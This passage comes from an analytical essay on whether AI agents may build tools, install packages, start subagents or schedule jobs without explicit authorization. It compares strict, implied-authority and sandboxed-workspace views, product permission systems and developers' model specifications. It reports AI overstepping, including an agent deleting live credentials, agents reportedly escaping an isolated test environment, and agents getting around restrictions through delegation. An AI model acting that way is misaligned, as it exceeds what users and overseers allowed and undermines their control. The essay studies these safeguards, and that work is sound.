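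To test PAuth, Sharma and colleagues adapted tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agent security, and added shopping tasks, for a total of 100. They also wrote 634 calls that departed from the tasks by changing an amount or recipient, using an unneeded tool or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 and referred them to the user. It completed 71 of the 100 tasks as originally worded without interrupting the user. After the researchers rewrote the vague tasks, it completed all 100.

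The perfect score depended heavily on the rewriting. One original task was to invite a new colleague to a chat service and add her to "the necessary channels", and the details were in somebody else's message. The new version gives her name, her email address and the two channels. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark is favourable, since most descriptions are clear and every tool is available. The perfect score is good evidence that PAuth can hold an agent to precise instructions. The figure of 71 is a better guide to requests as people write them, though even those requests came from a benchmark and not from real users.

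PAuth doesn't cover an agent that needs to build a tool, because Sharma and colleagues assume that the necessary tools exist. They write, "Missing APIs are a capability limitation, not an authorization problem." Each bank derives its slice from the task and a list of tools available at the start. A tool that the agent builds halfway through isn't in any slice, so the original task can't authorize a call to it. Sharma and colleagues also assume that the task is unambiguous, and suggest that an agent can read its interpretation back to the user first.

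PAuth also leaves the agent free to work however it likes between calls, including by writing code. Sharma and colleagues treat this as the agent's internal strategy, which the banks neither see nor rely on. PAuth strictly controls what reaches a bank, but it would have nothing to check if the invoice agent wrote a script and ran it on the user's own computer, where most of the building takes place.

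### Choosing permissions from the task

PAuth checks each call as it arrives. Another approach is to read the task first and give the agent only the permissions it seems to need. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a system that grants a permission only if it passes three checks. The permission must fall within a fixed limit for the user's department, a small language model must predict from the task description that the task requires it, and it must not break rules against dangerous combinations, such as reading a database while contacting outside websites.

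Noyan used 600 synthetic task descriptions from an invented company with six departments. Each had a label listing the minimum permissions it needed, out of 15. Noyan trained the model on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. To measure how much risk the system removed, Noyan gave each permission a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its danger. The weights total 31 points, which is the exposure of an agent that always holds every permission.

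Department limits alone removed 27.9% of that exposure, and the full system removed 84.4%. Nearly all the difference came from the model that read the task. The combination rules had no measurable additional effect in normal use because the model had already avoided the forbidden pairs.

These percentages should be interpreted carefully, since a system that granted no permissions would score 100%. The full system withheld at least one necessary permission in 23% of the test tasks, and the model by itself did so in 21%. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that real deployment would require a rate below 10% and a minimum level of precision. No setting met both conditions. When Noyan replaced the small model with Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, the rate fell to 11%, but the larger model gave unnecessary permissions in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small model at a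 comparable setting. All the test tasks were legitimate, so the study doesn't show how the system would perform when given a description written to mislead it.

In Noyan's system, every missing permission results from a decision, and in more than a fifth of tasks that decision was wrong. An agent that worked only with the permissions it had would often fail at legitimate work, but one that built its own way around each missing permission would restore the exposure the system had removed, even where the decision was right. The agent can still report what it lacks, so that someone with authority can correct the decision.

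### Steps nobody listed

The obvious objection to the strict view is that nobody can list every step in advance. Taken literally, the view implies that the user who wants a spreadsheet hasn't authorized the agent to create a temporary file, choose a column width or run the program that counts the scans. That would make the agent useless, and people would switch it off or approve every request without reading it.

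Its defenders reply that the user doesn't need to list everything in advance, because exceptions cover the routine steps and one further message covers most of the rest. When auto mode blocks something the user did want, Anthropic advises the user to say so in the next message and let Claude try again. If the same block keeps recurring, the user can write an exception in ordinary prose. After a block, Claude receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task within the same session. Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

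This reply works well when the user is at the keyboard, but less well when they have left the agent running overnight, which is one of the main reasons to use an agent. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so the extra message may come only after a block. For unattended jobs, Anthropic offers a stricter setting that refuses any action that would otherwise need a permission prompt. This suits jobs whose steps were planned in advance, but an agent that finds it is missing a tool can only do without it or stop.

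Relying on the extra message also means assuming that the user knows what to say. An accounts clerk can't name a text-recognition package, so the agent has to propose one, and the clerk then approves a name they have never seen. Saltzer and Schroeder describe the value of a required step before access as "an opportunity for human judgment about the need for access". The clerk can judge whether reading the scans is worth installing something, but not whether this package is safe. An employer with a list of approved packages would be a better judge of safety.

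Exceptions raise a different difficulty, because somebody has to decide which steps are routine. Anthropic allows declared packages because it expects users to want them, much as a court looks to the custom of a trade. The strict view therefore still relies on implied authority, but leaves the job of inferring it to the developer who writes the exceptions, a separate classifier or the bank, rather than the agent. This matters because the developer can consider an exception without a half-finished task waiting, and users can read it before they start, whereas they may never learn of an agent's judgement about one installation.

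### The strict view of the invoices

Read literally, the strict view would forbid even the throwaway script, because the user asked for a spreadsheet and never mentioned a program. Claude Code's rules are more sensible and let Claude write the script in the working folder without review. Running the script takes a shell command, which the classifier may have to review based on what the script would do. A script that reads local scans and writes a local spreadsheet should pass. Claude can also delete the script afterwards, because the rule against irreversible deletion covers files that existed before the session.

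The exception for declared packages may be less useful here, because a software project usually has a dependency file but an accounts clerk's folder of 40 scans probably doesn't. Without one, every package is undeclared, and under the strict view the agent must ask. "Install whatever you need" would be a weak approval by Claude Code's standards, because it names a kind of act but not the particulars. "Install this package in this folder" would be much better. For system-wide software, the message should also make clear that the user accepts a change to the whole computer, and an employer's deny rule would still override the user's approval.

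A second agent has no authority of its own. Claude Code's classifier checks the handover, applies the same rules to each of the second agent's actions, and reviews its work before the first agent receives the report. The request for a spreadsheet does not cover a nightly job either. If the user writes "run this script every night at two", the user has named the job, and the classifier can compare it with a specific instruction.

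The strict view and Claude Code's rules differ most on the online recognition service. On the strict view, a user who names the service and says to send it the scans has authorized the transfer. But the classifier may treat sending private invoices to an outside company as data exfiltration, and a message in the conversation can't override that. The user or the employer would first have to list the service as trusted in the settings, or the user would have to leave auto mode and then approve the transfer.

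## The view that an agent may build freely inside a bounded workspace

On the permissive view, where an agent builds a tool matters more than whether the user's words cover it. A user who gives an agent a bounded workspace has already agreed to whatever the agent makes there. Inside the workspace, permission and authority are the same, and a person can settle both before the task begins.

### The argument from reversibility

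The argument assumes that nothing the agent builds can affect anything outside the workspace and that the user can undo everything that happens inside it. Suppose both are true and the agent writes a bad script for reading scanned invoices. No outsider receives the scans, nothing else on the computer changes, and the user can delete the script and restore the folder. An approval prompt would have saved the user a few minutes at most, and answering it would also have taken time.

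Permission prompts also become less useful as their number grows. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of them, and that people who see many stop paying close attention. Someone who has approved nine scripts is unlikely to read the tenth. A single prompt before the agent leaves the workspace may protect the user better.

The argument fails if either assumption is false. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, Claude Code deleted the only copy of a live system's credentials from the folder it had been asked to tidy. Restricting it to that folder wouldn't have helped, but a backup would have. However, a backup can't recall an invoice that has already been sent.

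The main advantage of this view over the implied-authority view is that a defender doesn't have to show that the user wanted the tool or to decide what a task "reasonably needs". The view also fits fairly well with least privilege, because a person sets the limits in advance and the agent doesn't judge its own needs.

### How tool-making agents work

Research on tool-making agents gives some idea of what users gain from this freedom. When these agents find that their tools fall short, they typically write a program, test it and store it for reuse. Two projects from 2023 established this pattern. In one, Wang and colleagues built Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft and saved the programs it wrote as skills for later use.

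In the other, *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) divided the work between models. From three solved examples of a task, GPT-4 wrote a general Python function, which it tested on three more examples and packaged with instructions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper model, used the package to answer new questions. For scheduling meetings, the function looked for times when everyone was free. Another model, the dispatcher, compared each incoming task with the stored tools. If none fitted, a stronger model or a person solved the task, and the system collected such cases until it had enough to make a new tool.

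This arrangement performed as well as using GPT-4 for both jobs and cost much less. Both versions had the tools, so the comparison measures the saving from having a cheaper model use them. The tools also posed little danger, because a function that compares calendars calculates an answer without changing anything else on the computer.

*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that fixes bugs in real software projects and builds tools in the middle of a task. It starts with only a shell, and after each step it is prompted to consider whether a new tool would help. On one project it wrote a program that displays library catalogue records in readable form. It also wrote an editing tool that warns if the text to be replaced isn't there, whereas the usual shell command reports success and changes nothing.

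On the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 70.6% with the shell alone and 75.4% when it could also build tools. The average cost rose from 56 to 68 cents per problem. On the harder SWE-Bench Pro, the tool-building agent solved 45.8%, compared with 43.6% for an agent whose tools people had written. But GPT-5-Nano, a weak model, fell from 44% to 14% on a sample of 50 problems when it could build tools, because it often got stuck in a loop.

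*Unsupervised Tool Evolution for Coding Agents in Data-Lake Analytics* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes TEAL, a system that builds its tools before the real questions arrive. The questions are about a data lake, a large and untidy store of tables and documents. One model surveys the files and proposes tools, and another looks for wasted steps in the agent's practice attempts. The agent then repeats the practice questions with the new tools. Without needing the correct answers, TEAL keeps a tool if, in at least one repeat, the agent uses it, finishes without many extra steps, and doesn't swap a well-supported answer for a worse one.

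Yang and colleagues compared this with the same agent using only a shell and a file editor. With a limit of 15 steps per question, Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 63.2% to 72.5% on one benchmark and from 35.8% to 57.5% on another. With limits of 20 to 30 steps, tools developed under the same limit sometimes made results worse, but tools developed under a tighter limit still helped. This suggests that the shortage of steps had revealed where a tool was useful.

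Yang and colleagues note that their agent could nearly always proceed without a tool and mostly used tools to save steps. *Learning from Repair Experience* (2026), on agents that fix security flaws, likewise finds that tool-making mainly improves efficiency. This makes it harder to justify most of these tools as "necessary" under agency law, so they would have to count as incidental. The permissive view doesn't require a tool to be necessary or incidental.

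There is also evidence that self-made tools often don't help. *The Tool Illusion* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, found that tools written by people consistently improved results, while tools written by models mainly helped models clearly weaker than the one that wrote them. Testing seems to matter a great deal. When Yang and colleagues tried an earlier method that keeps every tool that runs without an error, the agent scored ten points lower on one benchmark than it did with no new tools. One of the method's search tools timed out in 121 of 126 calls. *Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that even leading models struggled to build a precise tool in one attempt.

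In both Live-SWE-agent and TEAL, the researchers expressly authorized the agent to build. The instructions for Live-SWE-agent, which *Learning from Repair Experience* reproduces, say that the agent "should at least create a simple edit tool". So while the results are good evidence that building can be useful, they don't show that someone who merely asks for a repair has agreed to it.

### Workspace rules in products

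Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows the permissive view quite closely. Under the standard settings described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can edit files and run commands in the working folder without asking. It asks before editing files elsewhere or running a command that needs the network. The operating system enforces these limits, and according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, they also apply to any program that Codex starts. A script that Codex writes therefore has no more access than Codex itself. OpenAI argues that enforcing limits this way spares users many approval prompts and keeps them from having to rely on the agent's intentions alone.

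Codex also takes some account of whether its changes can be undone. When it starts, it checks whether the folder is under version control, which records successive versions of a project's files. If so, it recommends the settings above; if not, read-only access. Even in a folder Codex can change, the directory that normally holds the version history stays read-only, so the agent can't tamper with the record the user would need to undo its work. But version control can restore only what someone has recorded, and OpenAI advises users to start with no unrecorded changes and to save versions often.

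The network rule matters for built capabilities because most packages come from the internet. Codex can write a tool freely but normally has to ask before downloading one. The hosted version of Codex can use the network during setup to install the packages specified for the project, then works offline unless the user has enabled internet access.

OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system, still in beta, that lets users extend the workspace beyond a single folder or make particular files inside it unreadable, such as those that hold passwords. For its own work, OpenAI requires Codex to stay inside the sandbox and get approval before contacting an unfamiliar site, according to the company's *Running Codex safely*.

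Claude Code's auto mode follows the permissive view for writing project files but not for running them. Writing these files skips the classifier, and Anthropic points out that users can review the edits through version control. Anthropic also offers a sandbox but considers it high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. This is a problem for the permissive view, since a workspace isolated enough to make building safe may also exclude much of what the agent needs to build with.

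*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies a similar rule on computers shared by many scientists. PegasusAI Studio lets coding agents write and run scientific workflows, which are linked series of computing jobs. An agent can edit files in the user's workflow and data directories without asking, but must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory. The paper explains that an unapproved edit to a shell profile (a file of commands that runs when a terminal opens) or to the agent's own settings could change the agent's permissions.

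Studio always requires confirmation before an agent submits a workflow, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands. In one case, an agent was analysing recordings of brain activity when its software container failed on some of the machines. It replaced the container with a portable bundle of the Python packages it needed, and the final run completed all 127 jobs. The bundle was a capability the agent had built, and Studio's rules let an agent put such files in the workflow directory without asking. The case shows that an agent can work productively under these rules, but most of Studio's users so far have been its developers and their collaborators, so other users might want confirmation at a different point.

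### If the workspace leaks

The most practical objection is that workspaces are often less closed than people believe. Pirch and colleagues tested four OpenClaw-type agents and found that several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a security test in July.

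Files in a workspace folder can also have effects outside it, even if the agent never breaches the sandbox. A change to the project's dependency file spreads to colleagues' machines, and a script that Codex can run only inside the sandbox has wider access if the user later runs it from an ordinary terminal.

Defenders of this view can reply that a leak is a fault in the isolation, which asking the user about each tool wouldn't fix. A user who approves a script called "read invoices" can't tell from the name that it will escape the container. Pirch and colleagues also think that established techniques from operating systems could fix many of the weaknesses they found. The reply is right that the isolation needs fixing, but it makes the agent's freedom depend on isolation that most users can't test, so the developer who deploys the agent has to test it for them. Even if an agent discovers that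 it can get out, it still isn't authorized to do so.

### What remains after the task

Helpers can stay in a workspace after the user has what they asked for. One search tool that TEAL produced relies on a 93-megabyte catalogue of the data lake, and another run produced a 6-gigabyte index. These sizes may be reasonable for a store that people query every day, but someone who wanted one answer would probably be surprised to find either on their disk.

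The usual reply is to make the workspace temporary. When the user deletes a container, the scripts and background programs inside it disappear. A nightly job on the user's computer normally needs an entry in the system's scheduler, which is outside the project folder, so the agent has to ask permission anyway. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that Live-SWE-agent reuses its tools mainly within the same repair, so an agent can get much of the benefit of building tools without keeping them.

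This reply works less well for a project folder that someone uses for years, or for systems such as TEAL whose purpose is to keep tools. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a useful but dangerous tool can persist indefinitely in a library of saved tools. A defender could accept a separate rule for keeping tools, so that the agent builds them freely but removes them at the end unless the user wants them.

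### What the user wanted

A boundary limits what the agent can do, but the user may not want everything it allows. At the company that deliberately left text recognition out of its invoice agent, a script that reads the scans would break policy even if it stayed in the folder and the user could delete it afterwards.

Defenders would answer that the company should have built its policy into the workspace's boundary, for example by keeping the scans out of the agent's folder or blocking recognition programs. They would add that the user can always rule something out with an instruction, and that the permissive view allows only what nobody has ruled out. This answer is fair if the company has considered that an agent might make its own tools. But a company that left out a tool may have thought that was enough, and until recently it would have been, because software couldn't write the missing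 part for itself.

It is also unclear how much a user agrees to by accepting a workspace. OpenAI describes it as a boundary the user has "already approved", and Codex may start with read-only access until the user says they trust the folder. A programmer probably understands what that trust allows, but an accounts clerk may think they have only agreed to let the agent open some invoices. Defenders can reasonably say that one clear explanation at the start is better than 30 prompts about scripts the clerk can't read, but the product then has to give that explanation.

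### The invoices inside a workspace

The answers for the invoice example depend on the kind of workspace. The table compares a project folder with a disposable container that holds copies of the scans. In both, the agent has no network access unless the user allows it.

| Option | Project folder | Disposable container |
|---|---|---|
| Throwaway script using a program already there | Go ahead | Go ahead |
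| Throwaway script sending scans to an online service | Ask | Ask |
| Declared package | Ask before downloading | Ask before downloading |
| Undeclared package | Ask before downloading | Ask before downloading |
| System-wide software with administrator rights | Ask | Ask before downloading, then install |
| Second agent | Go ahead under the same limits | Go ahead under the same limits |
| Scheduled helper | Ask | Go ahead, since it ends with the container |

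The permissive view is stricter about declared packages than either agency law or Claude Code, because the agent has to use the network to fetch them. It treats declared and undeclared packages alike, because the test is where the code enters the workspace, not who chose it. If the user allows network access to a public package site, both kinds become acceptable, regardless of the risks of running a stranger's code.

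Whether a task request authorizes an agent to install system-wide software can depend heavily on the workspace. In a disposable container, the installation affects only the container and is as easy to undo as writing a ten-line script.

A clerk's folder of scans is probably not under version control, so Codex would recommend read-only access and ask before creating any file, even a throwaway script. Giving the agent copies in a new folder would address the concern behind that recommendation, because the originals would be safe whatever the agent did. The clerk could then let it write and run any number of scripts.

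However, undoing the agent's work doesn't reverse what people have already done with it. If the script misreads a decimal point and the clerk pays a supplier $4,000 instead of $400, deleting the spreadsheet won't bring the money back. A permission prompt before the agent wrote the script probably wouldn't have prevented this, since the clerk couldn't have spotted the error in the code. It would help more if the agent checked the totals against some of the scans and told the clerk that it had written its own invoice reader.

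## What model developers' specifications tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude both cover what a model should do when a request leaves steps unstated. The two companies borrow from all three views. They want the model to interpret a request according to its purpose, much as under agency law, but also to stay within limits a person has accepted and to prefer reversible steps.

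Models may fall short of the aims these documents set. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that the text directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but also that training models is difficult. So although a rule against creating helpers unasked is good evidence of what a company wants, it only weakly indicates how often its models create them.

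### OpenAI's order of authority

OpenAI added its main rules for agents to its specification in September 2025. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) assigns every instruction one of five levels of authority, and higher levels override lower ones.

1. Root rules come only from the Model Spec itself, and nobody can override them.
2. System rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them between products.
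3. Developer instructions come from whoever builds a product on the model.
4. User instructions come from the person making the request.
5. Guidelines are defaults that context alone can override.

The Model Spec also contains user-level defaults, which hold until a user or developer explicitly changes them. A guideline can stop applying without an explicit change. For example, if a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, the guideline against swearing no longer applies, even if nobody mentions it. The October 2025 edition put OpenAI's rules on autonomous action at root level. Had they been guidelines, an agent could have treated a folder full of home-made scripts as a reason to relax them.

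This order of authority is easier to apply when instructions openly conflict than when they don't address a request. In one example, a developer has set up the model to give cooking advice, and a user asks for sports news. The model should decline because the request goes against the spirit of the developer's instructions, even though they never mention sport. By analogy, an agent that a company set up to process digital invoices might treat scanned ones as outside its job. But the company may have forgotten about scans, and the order of authority doesn't help the agent find out whether it did.

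Some text, including tool output and the model's earlier messages, has no authority of its own. Suppose a recognition program fails and prints an instruction to install a missing component with administrator rights. The agent can learn from the message what is missing, but the message isn't permission to install it. If the agent announced the installation three steps earlier, that isn't permission either.

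The October 2025 edition makes a small exception for tool output. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* explain that a model may sometimes treat relevant output as having implicit authority, if doing so fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. Setup instructions that the agent finds in a project's own files seem likely to qualify.

### Filling in what the user left out

In its March 2026 explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI writes that it expects an agent to fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the world. The model should therefore consider the purpose and context of an instruction as well as its wording. It should assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, unless something suggests otherwise, and it should avoid trivial questions. An agent that follows this advice won't ask the invoice user which column should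 hold the dates.

OpenAI also says the model must not pursue goals in ways that aren't "directly stated or logically dictated by the instructions". In its example, a user is having difficulties with a colleague. The model can suggest how to approach the colleague but must never send a message on its own initiative. Read strictly, "logically dictated" is narrower than agency law's "necessary or incidental", because a request for a spreadsheet doesn't dictate any particular script. But sending the message would take over a decision that the user had kept. A script that only reads the scans doesn't do that, so it is probably allowed.

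A separate rule forbids the model from pursuing aims of its own, such as accumulating computing power, data, credentials or other resources. It may consider such things only as a means of following its instructions. An agent can therefore build an invoice reader to read the invoices, but it has much less support for keeping the reader in case it is useful for a later task.

OpenAI tells its models to say when an instruction is beyond their capabilities, and then either do the parts they can or decline. This rule is straightforward for a chatbot with fixed abilities, but it is less clear whether it covers an agent that cannot yet read a scan but could write a program to do so in two minutes.

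### An agreed scope of autonomy

OpenAI comes closest to a direct answer in its rule on scope, which requires the agent and the user to share a clear understanding of how far the agent may go. OpenAI compares the agent to a consultant who has a scope of work with a client and needs "explicit or implicit agreement" on actions, subgoals and costs. Unlike the strict view, this rule accepts implicit agreement, so the user doesn't have to name every step.

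A scope covers the subgoals the agent may pursue, the side effects the user will accept (such as money spent or data used) and the points at which the agent must stop and ask. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a form with fields for the allowed tools, any constraints on them, the maximum cost and the deadline. Every scope needs a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope.

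A product's design can set the scope of what an agent may do. In OpenAI's example, a user has turned on a setting that applies code changes automatically and asks the agent to fix a memory leak, so the agent edits the code without asking anything further. The agent can also negotiate the scope with the user. When a user asks it to plan and book a business trip to London, it proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and waits for the user to agree before booking.

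The October 2025 edition doesn't list a trade's customs among the ways to set the scope. But the list is only illustrative, and the edition describes a coding assistant as having "understood boundaries", which programmers presumably understand because they know what is normal in programming. An accounts clerk may not know this, but OpenAI requires the understanding to be mutual, so a custom known only to the agent shouldn't count. This partly answers the worry that an agent will apply programmers' habits to people who don't share them.

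Once a scope exists, OpenAI doesn't allow the agent to exceed it, even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest. If the agent can't finish the task within the scope, or could do substantially better outside it, it must tell the user and ask for approval. OpenAI also warns against scopes so narrow that users get into the habit of approving everything.

Implied authority therefore helps determine how wide the scope is, and the strict view applies to everything beyond it. This division is sensible when the user and the agent have discussed the scope. But if the user types one sentence and leaves, the agent has to infer the limits that are supposed to constrain it.

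OpenAI prohibits its models from hacking, deceiving, acquiring resources, modifying themselves or creating subagents unless applicable instructions explicitly authorize it. If an agent delegates, every subagent must work within the same scope and obey later changes, including an order to stop.

In OpenAI's programming interface, an agent can create subagents only if the deploying developer turns that feature on. It is debatable whether turning it on counts as explicit authorization. The developer has deliberately made delegation available and outranks the user, which is a good argument that it does. But a setting is a technical permission, and the Model Spec calls for authorization in instructions. The developer can easily remove the doubt by adding a sentence about when the agent should delegate.

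### Side effects

OpenAI says agents should keep side effects minimal and proportionate to the task, even within an agreed scope. Its examples of side effects include spending money, deleting files, expanding permissions and sending sensitive data to a website. It particularly wants agents to avoid "bad surprises", meaning unexpected and lasting harm from something the user may not have intended to allow.

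OpenAI wants the agent to prefer steps it can reverse itself to steps the user would have to reverse. The permissive view has a weaker requirement, that the user can undo the work. A package that the agent can remove cleanly meets OpenAI's preference, but the clerk might need the IT department to undo a change to shared system files.

Before taking an irreversible step, the agent should consider making a backup, doing a trial run, and recording what it did and how to reverse it.

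When the agent can't find out what the user would prefer, it may make reasonable assumptions, provided the result would be acceptable across the plausible scenarios and avoids significant risks that nobody approved. If a fair number of employers forbid new software, installing it would not meet this standard, even if most users wouldn't mind.

OpenAI can be more cautious than the strict view. In one example, a user asks the agent to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. OpenAI wants the agent to propose archiving the emails instead, and to show the user the list of newsletters before unsubscribing. The user had asked for both actions, but they were hard to undo and the user hadn't seen exactly what they would affect.

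### The revision of October 2026

OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement where their instructions give no guidance. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the two editions and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged.

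The main change for built capabilities is that the principle on side effects has moved from root to user level, so a user can now explicitly set it aside, for instance by telling the agent it may leave whatever it likes on a test machine. Thezvi regrets the move but reports an assessment from Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that it makes no functional difference given what users could already do. That assessment seems roughly right, since the old rule already let users agree to particular side effects as part of the scope. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the changelog also promises clearer guidance on authorization and on trade-offs between goals.

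The new edition also tells the model not to get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. If a company has blocked a recognition program, an agent would seem to break this rule by writing its own version or asking a second agent to run one. The rule doesn't settle cases where the program is missing but not blocked.

In another passage, OpenAI says the model may point out that a user will probably regret sending an angry email, but shouldn't treat that prediction as "a decision the user has already made". Although the passage is about people's considered preferences, not the choice of software, the distinction applies well to an agent that predicts its user would approve an installation and proceeds as if the user had.

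Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the limits on scope remain strict, and describes a new example in which a user tells the agent to do whatever it takes to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers, but the agent may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay. By the same reasoning, "do whatever it takes to read these invoices" wouldn't authorize every possible way of reading them.

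Thezvi complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. This criticism could apply to the flight example, because hardly anyone would think the user had authorized a lie about a death. An example where the agent needed an unfamiliar but harmless package would have been more useful.

### How Claude should read a request

Anthropic relies less on rules. *Claude's new constitution* says the company wrote the constitution primarily for Claude and gave reasons for the values in it. Anthropic treats the constitution as the final authority, so Claude's other training and instructions should be consistent with it. Thezvi contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action.

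*Claude's constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. Claude should consider the person's immediate request, the goal behind it and their unstated standards. In the invoice example, the person asks for a spreadsheet, and their goal may be to pay suppliers correctly. Their unstated standards probably include accurate totals and no damage to the computer. An agent that considers all of these has reason to build an invoice reader, but also to build as little as possible.

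They also suggest that Claude ask what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, and then adjust for the ways it differs from a human professional. Such a professional stays within what they have been asked and authorized to do, and takes care with the tools and access others have entrusted to them. This test resembles the reasonable person test in agency law, but with a higher standard of character.

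Adjusting for Claude's differences from a human employee mostly favours caution. Claude often has less information about the wider situation than an employee would, and it may have no colleague to consult. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same choices, so a bookkeeper's mistake, such as wrongly assuming that an employer doesn't mind new software, can be repeated in thousands of offices if a model tends to make it.

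The constitution also says that waiting for an answer can seriously delay long tasks. Claude should look for ways to ask questions while it keeps working, or to make its choices clear and reversible. It should be most willing to pause just before a potentially destructive action. If it can't find a way to do the task as specified, it should report this instead of working around a safeguard.

The most relevant rules on acquiring capabilities concern safety. Claude shouldn't seek to gain or maintain power in unauthorized ways, and shouldn't take high-stakes actions on its own that its principals have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. A script that reads invoices gives Claude no meaningful power, but collecting extra credentials along the way might. Because the second rule covers actions that principals "would prohibit if asked", Claude has to consider objections that nobody has raised.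 That wording doesn't make silence count as consent, though, and careful readers could disagree about how much it permits when the stakes are low.

### The invoices under both documents

OpenAI's sections on autonomy and side effects mention subagents but not writing a script, installing a package or scheduling a job. Anthropic's constitution is even more general and leaves such details to product rules like those of Claude Code. The answers below therefore require some interpretation. "Disputed" marks options for which a careful reader could defend either answer.

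| Option | Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Throwaway script using a program already there | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| Throwaway script sending scans to an online service | Ask | Ask |
| Declared package | Disputed | Probably go ahead |
| Undeclared package | Disputed | Disputed |
| System-wide software with administrator rights | Ask | Ask |
| Second agent | Disputed if the developer has only switched it on | Go ahead within the first agent's authority |
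| Scheduled helper | Not authorized | Not authorized |

The throwaway script is clearly within the agent's scope if that scope includes a shell, since running scripts is an ordinary use of a shell. If the scope lists only narrow tools, the script is probably outside it, because OpenAI's field for allowed tools would be pointless if an agent could add to the list whenever it needed another tool.

Using the online service resembles one of OpenAI's examples, in which a user gives their income and social security number and asks about a tax credit. The agent finds a page that offers instant verification through a web address containing both numbers. In the example, the agent should keep looking for a legitimate source and not send the data. A reputable recognition service would be less suspicious, but the invoices are still sensitive. A conscientious bookkeeper would also ask before giving a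 client's invoices to an outside company.

The argument for installing the declared package is that the project's own file shows what its members accept, so the agent has implicit agreement. The package is also fairly easy to remove. The argument against is that the scope of the task depends on an understanding with this user, who may never have opened the file. The professional test makes the constitution somewhat more favourable to installing the package, because a competent newcomer would normally install what the project lists.

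OpenAI's ban on unauthorized "resource acquisition" doesn't seem meant to cover the undeclared package if it is a free library of ordinary size. Downloaded software is literally a resource the agent has acquired, but OpenAI lists the phrase beside hacking and deception, and its other rule on resources mentions computing power, data and credentials. Even if the ban doesn't apply, the agent still has to decide whether the installation falls within the scope, which is doubtful for an office clerk. Under the constitution, the answer similarly depends on whether a good professional in that office would feel free to install the package.

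"Self-modification" is hard to apply as well. The term clearly covers an agent that rewrites its own code, but not one that leaves an invoice-reading script in the invoice folder. If the agent saves the same script as a skill that loads whenever it starts, though, it changes what it can do in every later session, and OpenAI would have reason to require explicit authorization.

The constitution has no comparable requirement that Claude get explicit authorization before starting a second agent, but under it, authority can't grow as one agent delegates to another. If the second agent says the user approved an installation, Claude should treat this only as a report of an approval and check it before relying on it for anything serious.

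The nightly job has the least support. The invoice user agreed to one spreadsheet, and under the Model Spec the agent's scope must expire. Exempting the job because the agent has stopped and only a script is running would make that time limit easy to evade. A professional who wanted to offer the service would hand over the spreadsheet and ask whether the user would like new invoices added automatically.

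## Whether an agent can tell what its user would accept

On the implied-authority view, an agent has to judge what its user would accept, and OpenAI and Anthropic ask their models to make much the same judgement. Defenders of the strict view doubt that an agent in the middle of a task can do this reliably. How reliable the agent needs to be depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do and how much trouble it is to ask the user.

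### A rule for acting or asking

Let *p* be the chance that the user would approve a step, *H* the harm if the agent takes the step and the user would not have approved, and *c* the cost of asking. If the agent goes ahead without asking, the user loses nothing with probability *p* and loses *H* with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*H*. If the agent asks, the user loses *c* whatever the answer, but the agent then takes the step only with approval. Acting is therefore better than asking when

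(1 − *p*)*H* < *c*.

Suppose we measure all losses in minutes of the user's time, and a question takes two minutes to read and answer. Three steps from the invoice example might then look like this.

| Step | *p* | *H* | (1 − *p*)*H* | *c* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway script | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 | 2 | Act |
| Undeclared package | 0.95 | 60 | 3 | 2 | Ask |
| Software installed with administrator rights | 0.6 | 300 | 120 | 2 | Ask |

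These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why likely approval isn't enough to justify acting without asking. The user is as likely to approve the package as the script, but the agent should ask about the package because an unwanted one could take an hour to sort out. The agent doesn't need to estimate *p* for the script, because even if the user were certain to object, deleting it would take less time than answering a question about it.

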